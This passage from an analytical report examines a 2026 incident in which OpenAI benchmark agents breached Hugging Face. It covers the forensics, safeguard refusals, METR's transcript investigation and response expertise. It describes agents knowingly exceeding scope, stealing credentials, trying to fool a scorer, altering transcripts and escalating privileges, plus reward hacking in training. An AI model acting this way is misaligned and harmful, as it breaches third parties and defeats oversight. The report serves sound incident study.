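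The start time is also unclear, because OpenAI's report dates the break-in at Modal's customer to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. The clocks may not have been synchronized, or the two companies may have counted different events as the start. Someone with both sets of logs could probably settle this quickly.

Accounts of what the agents took also differ. In the copy at skybrian-links, Hugging Face says that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions stored in five datasets. The copy at Schneier on Security states only that the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" to the tests. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) covers an early post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, and reports that the models extracted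 three partial datasets. The two counts could both be correct if the agents accessed five datasets and extracted parts of three, but a reader cannot confirm this.

### What language models did in the analysis

Before the investigation began, Hugging Face's system for sorting through security telemetry, which uses language models, flagged the compromise by linking several weak signals. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the system failed to pass the alert to the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is consistent with this, as its list of fixes includes a change that lets a serious signal page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

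Hugging Face investigated by running analysis agents over the full log of the intruder's actions. These agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The intruder had split its payloads (the code and data it sent) into chunks and encrypted them, and the company used a language model to decode most of them.

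Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The claim is plausible. If an analyst spent one minute on each of the 17,613 actions, the first reading alone would take about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour working days. A large team could divide the work, but its members would have to notice connections between entries that different people had read.

A fast analysis can still be wrong, and the intruder wrote much of the text that the models read. People could check the analysis by rebuilding randomly chosen clusters by hand. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the clusters, or about 60, contained a mistake. Outsiders cannot do this from the published replay, which shows representative commands and removes or disguises credentials, machine names and indicators. The check would also miss any action the logs didn't record.

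The analysis may not have cleanly separated real damage from decoys. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Responders could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies. They would have had less need to replace so many machines if they had fully trusted the analysis, though they may simply have been cautious.

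### What may be missing

Hugging Face acknowledges gaps in its reconstruction. It counts only the actions it could recover, and it retrieved only some of the agents' logs and decoded most but not all of the payloads. Two outside groups have since found material that allows a partial check of the result.

The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. Its analysis, republished as SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, lists 544 objects, of which HiddenLayer retrieved 510. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8% of the campaign. For that period, HiddenLayer could rebuild part of the operation command by command, using files the agents had left behind instead of either company's logs. If Hugging Face compared its own timeline with HiddenLayer's for those hours, it would get some idea of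 how many actions it had missed.

*Swarm traces* draws on a much larger collection. In September, its investigators found that the agents had stored pieces of code in chains of shortened web links, which were still public more than two months after the attack. They wrote programs that followed the links and reassembled over 80,000 payloads. Some were encrypted with a key stored in a different chain, so an investigator who missed one chain might be unable to read another.

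The figures of more than 80,000 payloads and 17,600 actions count different things, so they can't be compared directly. Hugging Face told the Swarm traces investigators that the payloads matched its own findings and duplicated ones it already had. If so, its reconstruction may be close to complete for this part of the attack. However, the company had not known about the list of links, so its search for copies of the stolen material was incomplete. It had revoked the exposed access keys in July, which limited the harm the copies could do.

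### Why hosted models refused the evidence

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models hosted by their providers. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channels used to control the intrusion, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Both might well submit the same text and ask the same questions, such as what a piece of hidden code does or which passwords it contains. In its disclosure, Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how many requests were blocked, so outsiders cannot judge whether some models were more useful than others or whether a differently worded request would have worked.

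The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its weights are open, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Hugging Face did so, and reports that no attacker data, and none of the credentials mentioned in that data, left its environment. This claim can only apply to the work with GLM-5.2, because the team had presumably already sent some attack material to the commercial providers in the earlier requests that the safeguards blocked.

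Hugging Face kept its logs confidential by running GLM-5.2 in-house. Using the model through another company's servers would also have avoided the refusals, but it would have exposed the logs to that company. The risk is greater when the AI agent behind a breach is unknown, because the company hosting the model may turn out to be the agent's operator. It would then have received the affected organisation's evidence before anyone knew it was involved.

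### The case for the safeguards

Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and HiddenLayer's findings help explain why such measures exist. Anyone could open the two repositories during the attack, and they contained a working credential for a cloud account and a database password with no expiry date. A criminal could have given those files to a hosted model and asked it to list every credential and what each one gave access to. Hugging Face needed much the same list to revoke the credentials, so a provider that accepted any user's claim to be a responder would have helped the criminal as well as Hugging Face.

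The refusals soon became part of a wider argument about open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia, announcing an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, argued that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, Help Net Security reports. But he disputed that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Both companies have a commercial interest, as Nvidia sells hardware for running open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

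Both sides draw broader conclusions from the Hugging Face case than it supports. A capable open-weight model helped a defender, but one case is not enough to determine how often such models help attackers. The attack came from closed models whose operator had deliberately switched off the safeguards.

Providers can also lift some restrictions for people they have vetted. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Verified access could solve the problem of refusals for responders who have enrolled before an incident and tested the service with realistic material, but confidential logs would still leave the organisation. Lee argues that an exception process is no substitute for a model that the team has already tested. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the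 "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

Keeping a local model ready seems the safer plan for an organisation that can afford it. Hugging Face had an advantage because running AI models is its business. A hospital or a small retailer might lack the hardware or staff, and would probably depend on an outside response firm that already had a local model ready.

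### Ordinary forensics at a larger scale

Most of the reconstruction was familiar work for investigators, who have long recovered logs from machines that intruders used as a base, compared those logs with the victim's records, decoded hidden programs and searched for stolen credentials. Hugging Face concluded that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that existing detection rules already cover several stages of the attack.

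Some of these jobs were harder because the agents' successful path lay among thousands of useless actions from failed attempts. Lee writes that each early probe, on its own, fell below the threshold for escalation. Linking weak signals and reading large logs are old problems in security, and language models are a new tool for them. An experienced forensic analyst could learn to use these models and check their output without becoming an alignment researcher.

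The misleading evidence is more likely to be new. Human intruders also leave false traces, but usually to deceive someone. OpenAI's agents scattered test code and commentary through Hugging Face's systems, apparently without meaning to mislead anyone. An analyst who asks what an intruder hoped to gain from a strange file may therefore look for a plan that never existed. Knowing how agents behave and what the test contained helps analysts avoid this mistake. Rebuilding from clean copies avoids the problem but destroys evidence unless responders first save an image of the old system.

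The records were least conclusive about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's answers, and their commands matched their submissions to the evaluation, which supports this. HiddenLayer found tools that went well beyond that goal, including ones for listing everything in a cloud account and reading stored backups. It also found a change to a software image but could not determine why it was made. Judging by the tools alone, HiddenLayer could not distinguish the agents from an intruder with much broader aims.

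## Explaining an AI agent's conduct from its transcripts

OpenAI held the transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which are the records that bear most directly on the agents' purpose. Three outside researchers studied them at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The Indian Express calls the 91-page report the most comprehensive account of the incident yet.

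### What METR wanted to ask and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a framework for investigations of this kind. It covers a model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do and under which conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions. The first concerns the misconduct: which models took part, in what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second concerns its causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it.

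METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar conduct. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggests ablation, which means removing part of the training data to study its influence on the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first one could give the public basic facts sooner.

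OpenAI and METR agreed on a narrow one with seven questions. They asked which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six have close counterparts in METR's framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three of the framework's topics:

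- whether the conduct belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it.

The study also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. It could therefore explain the attack through the aims and beliefs in the agents' written reasoning, but not why OpenAI had trained a model that reasons this way. It also could not address whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, although METR itself had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder reports.

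### Three visits

OpenAI planned one visit of two days and ended up hosting three.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | State of the investigation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full message-board data had arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
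| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, from which the researchers could follow the agents' joint projects |

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as their number. The first 285 or so came from searches for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such searches find agents that took part in the break-in but may miss those that helped prepare for it. OpenAI chose most of the final set by a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board's location.

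OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the board. More than a million were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. The rest included about 63,000 separate messages.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered the analysis, much as commercial safeguards had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the researchers a version without them. The researchers also questioned nine members of OpenAI's research staff in some depth.

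### Tracing 100 messages to test the data

Even a very large collection of transcripts can leave out the agents that mattered most. Wijk and colleagues tested for this by trying to trace messages on the message board back to the transcripts. If they had every relevant transcript, they should be able to find where an agent wrote any given message.

On the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had AI analysts search for who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysts found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the researchers back to work with a fuller set of transcripts.

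With the final set, the analysts found the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly drawn messages. For six more they identified a likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off early or because a reset of the agent's virtual computer had wiped part of it. They could not trace the last message to anyone. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

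Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 only just supports these conclusions. Taken alone, finding 99 of 100 authors is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, and finding 93 of 100 actions is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. Even the lower bounds are far above the 30% for the earlier set.

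The test counts messages rather than agents. An agent that read the board but rarely posted would hardly affect the result, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would appear in neither the sample nor the final search. Agents also exchanged some files elsewhere, though the researchers think this was a small part of the traffic. Still, the method needs few resources, and other investigators could reuse it wherever agents leave traces outside their transcripts, such as in the logs of an affected organisation.

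### From a message to a motive

Most messages on the board made little sense on their own. The first was a string of capitalised words asking for ideas about a particular bug. To explain a message like that, the researchers had to find its author and read the reasoning that came just before it, then find the agents that read it and see what they did next.

The researchers traced the search for Hugging Face credentials through the agents' transcripts. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that had started the board came across a restricted Hugging Face dataset that it thought might be useful. It considered in its reasoning whether to ask the other agents for credentials, then posted about this on the board. At about 09:40 the next day, a second agent found two working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. The researchers think a third agent had probably given it the job, but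 they are less sure of this because the only evidence is a single line in the second agent's reasoning about needing to report to the third. At Hugging Face, the use of those credentials might have looked like any other valid login.

The researchers could follow only a small number of episodes this closely, so they automated most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts 12 times, looking each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Additional AI analysts read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote reports on them. The researchers read selected passages themselves, mostly ones they had found through these reports.

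### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an unsolvable task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the flaw that the task specifies. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by an unintended route.

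From then on, much of the agents' activity on the board was aimed at learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Agents hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, and some thought that part of the scorer might be there too. As far as the researchers could establish, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs that the attack was based on this mistake.

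Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues argue that learning about the scorer mattered more. To measure this, their AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and labelled every reason that appeared in each agent's reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
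| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Answers to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the analysts judged that about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% were after answers or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could want another run's record to study how it was scored. The agents' situation is better evidence of their motives than these percentages. Any agent on the board could already get the correct answer to its task, and many were convinced that no legitimate solution existed, so a stolen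 answer would have been of little use to them.

The agents often had no definite plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that old logs might contain something new, that it had a large budget left, and that it could help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. An investigator who assumed that every agent was trying only to raise its own score would have misread much of this behavior.

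A misalignment incident requires that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, and the transcripts are clearest on this point. One agent noted that the user had authorised attacks only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such passages are hard to read as a misunderstanding of the task. However, the researchers searched only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point, so they cannot say how many of the 700 agents knew.

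A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

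### Estimated times and a model that nobody could run

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. Without those times, it is hard to tell which of two agents had an idea first, or whether a message came before the act it seems to have prompted. The researchers estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spacing the steps in between evenly. If an agent learned the time at 10:00 and 10:30 and took 60 steps in between, this method would date the 20th step to 10:10. But if the first step had taken 20 minutes and the rest were evenly spaced, the 20th would have come at about 10:23.

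To test the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from the known times around it. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the discovery of the credentials came before the break-in, which happened most of a day later, but not to show which of two agents acted first when they were only a minute apart.

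The researchers also could not run the main model, which was a more serious limit. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to research, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a cautious way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the reruns that alignment researchers would normally use to look for a cause, such as giving the model a solvable task or removing the message board to see whether it still attacked.

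This matters most for the seventh question, on whether the test contributed. Wijk and colleagues answer that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package store and then to the board. OpenAI's finding that unsolved tasks dominated the discussion on the board supports this explanation. But the transcripts cover agents that found the board, with no matching set of agents that did not. Measuring how much an impossible task raised the risk would require such a comparison or a rerun. OpenAI seems to have kept the model in encrypted form, so someone could still do a rerun later.

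### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained over 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some parts in response. They say that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

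An OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents' training had rewarded or taught collaboration with other agents in certain cases. Readers have to take this on trust. One of the marked gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and any further explanation of the model's behaviour would need that information.

This could explain why they so readily took assignments from one another, but the researchers could not investigate it within the agreed scope.

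### AI analysts reading AI transcripts

People could not have read these records unaided. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would hold about two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow.

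The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. The researchers took a while to notice some of these errors, and they expect that others remain.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the submission.

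GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A passage in which an agent admits that it is out of bounds is still good evidence, no matter which model found it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on searches that turned up very little, which could also happen if the analyst was too charitable. Later investigators could measure how much deception the analyst misses by planting known cases among the transcripts and counting how many it reports. They could also have another developer's model repeat part of the search.

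The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had altered entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%, although every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test. Investigators therefore need to check important entries against logs that the agent could not change. Wijk and colleagues concede that they might have missed skilful alterations, but they would then have expected to find some half-successful attempts too. The chains of thought look more trustworthy than the recorded actions, because a search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

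### Objections to the scope

Critics objected that the period the investigation covered left out the message boards in training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI said it ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is a sensible end date for a study of the Hugging Face breach, but it leaves out events that would help explain the agents' behaviour.

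Critics also questioned whether the investigation was independent. OpenAI decided what the researchers could see, provided the models they worked with, and could cut their text. It will also decide whether to invite anyone next time. Some critics thought METR should have publicly withdrawn when it became clear how much the agreed scope excluded.

Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their handling of this case might give developers a reason to exclude outsiders from the next one. They say this influenced their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also think bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, and they call the arrangement an excellent precedent.

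The three visits partly bear them out. By continuing to ask, the researchers went from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300, and they learned of the altered entries only on the last visit. If they had walked out in early August, the public would have had little beyond OpenAI's own report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by the lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture in OpenAI's report, and found METR's report far more alarming.

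METR may have had more bargaining power than it used. OpenAI had already announced that METR would assess the models' behaviour, so a public withdrawal would have embarrassed OpenAI. METR could have asked for a second stage on causes in return for accepting a narrow first one. That second stage would need the transcripts from training in May and June, earlier saved versions of the main model, and permission to run it. More transcripts from the week of the attack would not replace these.

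## Which skills an investigation needs and whether they form a separate expertise

METR's researchers explained much of the agents' conduct. Other people, many of them ordinary security staff, stopped the breach, preserved the records and decided what would happen to the model. The table divides the response into seven tasks, based on the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues.

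| Task | Skill it needs | Who did it in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Judging alerts; knowing what the agents were allowed to do | OpenAI's on-call responders; Hugging Face's staff, with an automated alert system |
| Containment | Managing networks, cloud systems and credentials; finding every running copy of the model | Responders at both companies |
| Preserving evidence | Forensic copying; knowing which transcripts and model versions matter | OpenAI kept the package store's contents and the agents' files; Hugging Face retrieved sandbox logs |
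| Timeline | Analysing logs and decoding hidden commands | Hugging Face, with a language model and outside forensic specialists; OpenAI, with CrowdStrike |
| Explaining behaviour | Reading transcripts; running experiments on models; searching training records | METR and Redwood Research for the transcripts; OpenAI for the training |
| Deciding whether a model may run again | Testing its behaviour and its containment; authority to accept the remaining risk | OpenAI, which does not name the people who decide |
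| Notifying others | Law and communication; knowing who was affected | OpenAI told Hugging Face, JFrog and the public; Hugging Face told the public and law enforcement |

Much of this work resembled the response to a human intrusion. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six software containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) added that CrowdStrike was helping to check what the models had done on both companies' networks, which is also a normal job for a security firm.

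Containing the model itself was less familiar work. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using its family of models was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version that was still in light use. It also stopped work on models derived from the main one. This required knowing which models were derived from which, and a training engineer is more likely to know that than a security responder.

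### The argument for a distinct expertise

The argument that this work needs its own experts has four premises:

- The evidence differs from the evidence in an ordinary intrusion.
- The questions differ, because investigators want to know why a model acted as it did.
- The decisions differ, because someone has to judge whether the model can safely run again.
- Neither a security responder's training nor an alignment researcher's covers all of this.

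Even if all four are true, the conclusion that one person should have all the skills also depends on something going wrong when specialists divide the work. An operation, for example, may need a surgeon and an anaesthetist without needing anyone who is both.

Agents leave records that human intruders don't. In a response plan for security teams, SC Media lists six kinds: the agent's prompt and context, the tools it could use, a log of its actions, a record of who gave it authority, its outputs and their later effects, and its configuration at the time. SC Media recommends feeding these records into the tools analysts already use rather than building a separate monitoring system for agents, since nobody would watch it. It also proposes testing whether the organisation can take any agent's credential and trace the authority behind it back to a person within two minutes. Many organisations would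 probably fail this test, but a responder could learn to trace authority this way without studying alignment.

Sources agree less on how much of an agent's reasoning investigators should expect to have. SC Media advises teams not to rely on it, because most commercial systems do not expose it, and to record instead what the agent had available at each step, what it chose and what came back. Forrester, a research firm that promotes its own framework for securing agents, recommends that companies also keep intermediate reasoning, so that investigators do not have to infer intent from "infrastructure crumbs". SC Media's advice is more realistic for a company that rents its model. In the Hugging Face case, though, a record of choices alone might not have revealed that the agents' reasoning expressed concern about a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

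Even with the reasoning, investigators can misread the evidence. Wijk and colleagues at first took the word PHASEONE on the message board to mean a phase of some joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to the agent that had been coordinating hundreds of others. Formal training in either field probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

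When a person directs the attack, investigators mostly ask what they would ask about any hacker, but the questions change when an agent acts outside its operator's intent. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how readily a model would attack again, so it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a commercial product.

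Conventional forensics would not have produced that finding, which is useful to anyone who writes instructions for an agent. But it is hard to apply to the breach. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary and does not say which model it tested, and it had stopped running the main one by 25 July.

**Decisions.** A team can rebuild a compromised server from a clean copy, but a model may not have one, because any habit it learned in training is present in every copy. OpenAI now decides case by case whether a model may run, depending on the work, and sets conditions on its network access, instructions, monitoring and review. As of its August report, OpenAI still had ExploitGym switched off and had not automatically cleared less risky hacking tests.

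Testing can inform such a decision but can't settle it. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about one run in 330, at 95% confidence. A company that then launched 30,000 agents could expect up to about 90 of them to misbehave. These estimates also assume that the test runs resemble real use. The agents attacked Hugging Face as a group after they found one another on a message board, so testing each agent alone might miss the problem. An alignment researcher could point this out, but expertise in models does not give anyone the authority to decide how much risk other companies should bear.

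**Training.** SANS, which sells security courses, matched its own courses to the failures in the Hugging Face breach and acknowledges that no single course covers a whole incident. It groups security leaders' concerns into six areas, including detection, investigation and credential management. None of the six areas covers explaining why an agent did what it did.

Alignment researchers have different gaps. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not work out why. They knew only that a large part of two batches, launched at different times, had ended at the same point. An engineer with access to the records of when OpenAI started and stopped its jobs might have explained this quickly.

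So the four premises hold reasonably well for breaches that an operator did not intend. It is less clear that dividing the work does harm. The best evidence of harm is the alert of 27 June, after which responders let the hacking test continue. One phone call to a colleague who knew the test might have led them to stop it, but only if they had realised they needed to call.

On-call responders may not have long to recognise unusual behaviour. On the weekend of 11 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A specialist who was only available on Monday would have been too late. Responders therefore need to be able to recognise unusual behaviour and reach someone who understands it, but they don't have to be able to explain it themselves.

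### The case for standard response, done faster

Many security practitioners doubt that agents require much that is new. SANS reports that at Hugging Face's debrief for security leaders, one question was whether the company's response had simply been the standard playbook run faster, and the answer was mostly yes. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* makes the same case for attacks by people using AI. Attackers still need a way in, still move between machines and still take data out by routes that defenders can observe, but automation lets them work through their attempts in days instead of weeks.

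On this view, an agent is another privileged identity, like a service account that a program uses to log in. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends few permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring for accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Forrester quotes Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, as writing shortly before the breach became public that an agent that drifts from its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack".

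OpenAI's timeline supports this advice. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens for the package store that were valid for a year. Ten days later, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Short-lived credentials and a thorough clean-up would have made both steps harder, regardless of the agents' reasoning.

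The same timeline also shows where the advice falls short. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it stopped giving new research workloads the shared login, yet agents regained internet access two days later, before they had the year-long tokens. The comparison to insiders also fails here, because a company can suspend an employee it catches being dishonest, whereas OpenAI went on to launch tens of thousands more agents, many of them on the same model.

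SANS sells the courses it recommends, and Sophos sells monitoring and incident response, so both benefit if customers believe they need more of the skills these companies already offer. This interest doesn't make them wrong. SANS also concedes that a few capabilities are new, including a language model that the team controls and has approved in advance.

The case for relying on standard incident response is strongest for organisations that agents break into. Hugging Face could close the security holes, replace its credentials and rebuild its machines before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI needed more than these steps, because it was deciding whether to launch the next batch of agents.

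### Can responders replay the fault?

Microsoft argues that responders to AI incidents cannot rely on replaying a fault to confirm that it is fixed, so it recommends repairing in stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next day, they look for related cases and widen the restrictions. They change the model or its filters later, and keep monitoring after each stage because the problem may return under untested conditions. Microsoft also wants someone clearly in command, who need not be the leading technical expert.

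This is sensible, but its starting point only partly fits a breach. Much of Microsoft's discussion concerns models that produce harmful text, where the output is itself the incident. In July 2026, the agents also used flaws in ordinary software, which people could replay. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in the package store and confirm that the patches worked. The agents' search for another flaw after OpenAI had closed the previous one was harder to replay.

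Responders may neglect software that could be fixed the same day if they treat the whole breach as unpredictable. They may also declare the incident over too soon if they look only at the software. Microsoft, which sells security products, writes about broken models of response but also says that most of the fundamentals still hold.

### The case for looking at training

Responders can patch the software without learning why the agents kept looking for ways around their limits, so METR's framework, as The Decoder reports, also covers training. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

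In one case OpenAI found when searching its training records, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the library was stored. It used the flaw to reach the original, which it copied exactly. It received a reward for this, which made similar conduct more likely in future.

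Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it display a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. After a broad search, the agent found that its browser was running with full administrative rights, gave itself the same rights and changed the time directly. OpenAI says that in cases like this one, the model received a reward for going outside the intended tools. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the breach.

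A security responder might have found the flaws in these two tasks, but would have had no particular reason to examine old training exercises while investigating a break-in at another company. Alignment researchers know that rewarding a shortcut in one setting can encourage shortcuts elsewhere, and they know how to search for this, which is a strong reason to include them in the investigation.

The role of training can still be overstated. OpenAI attributes the breach to impossible tasks, a model that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. Training is relevant to at least the persistence and the willingness to collaborate, but the company could have removed the impossible tasks or closed the message board without retraining any model. A rise in probing during training is also only suggestive evidence of a cause. A stronger test would be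 the ablation that METR suggests, which here would mean training a version of the model without the flawed tasks and comparing how often the two versions attack. This would be expensive, and only the developer could easily do it.

METR has a stake in this view, since it conducts such investigations and its influence depends on developers and the public seeing them as necessary. Alignment research does seem indispensable for preventing a recurrence, but it would have been little help to Hugging Face during the break-in, when the company did not know which model it was dealing with.

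### A link between experts who already exist

The necessary experts may exist but have no arrangement for working together. One early-stage proposal, published to invite criticism, describes a possible arrangement for the first 72 hours after a serious AI incident.

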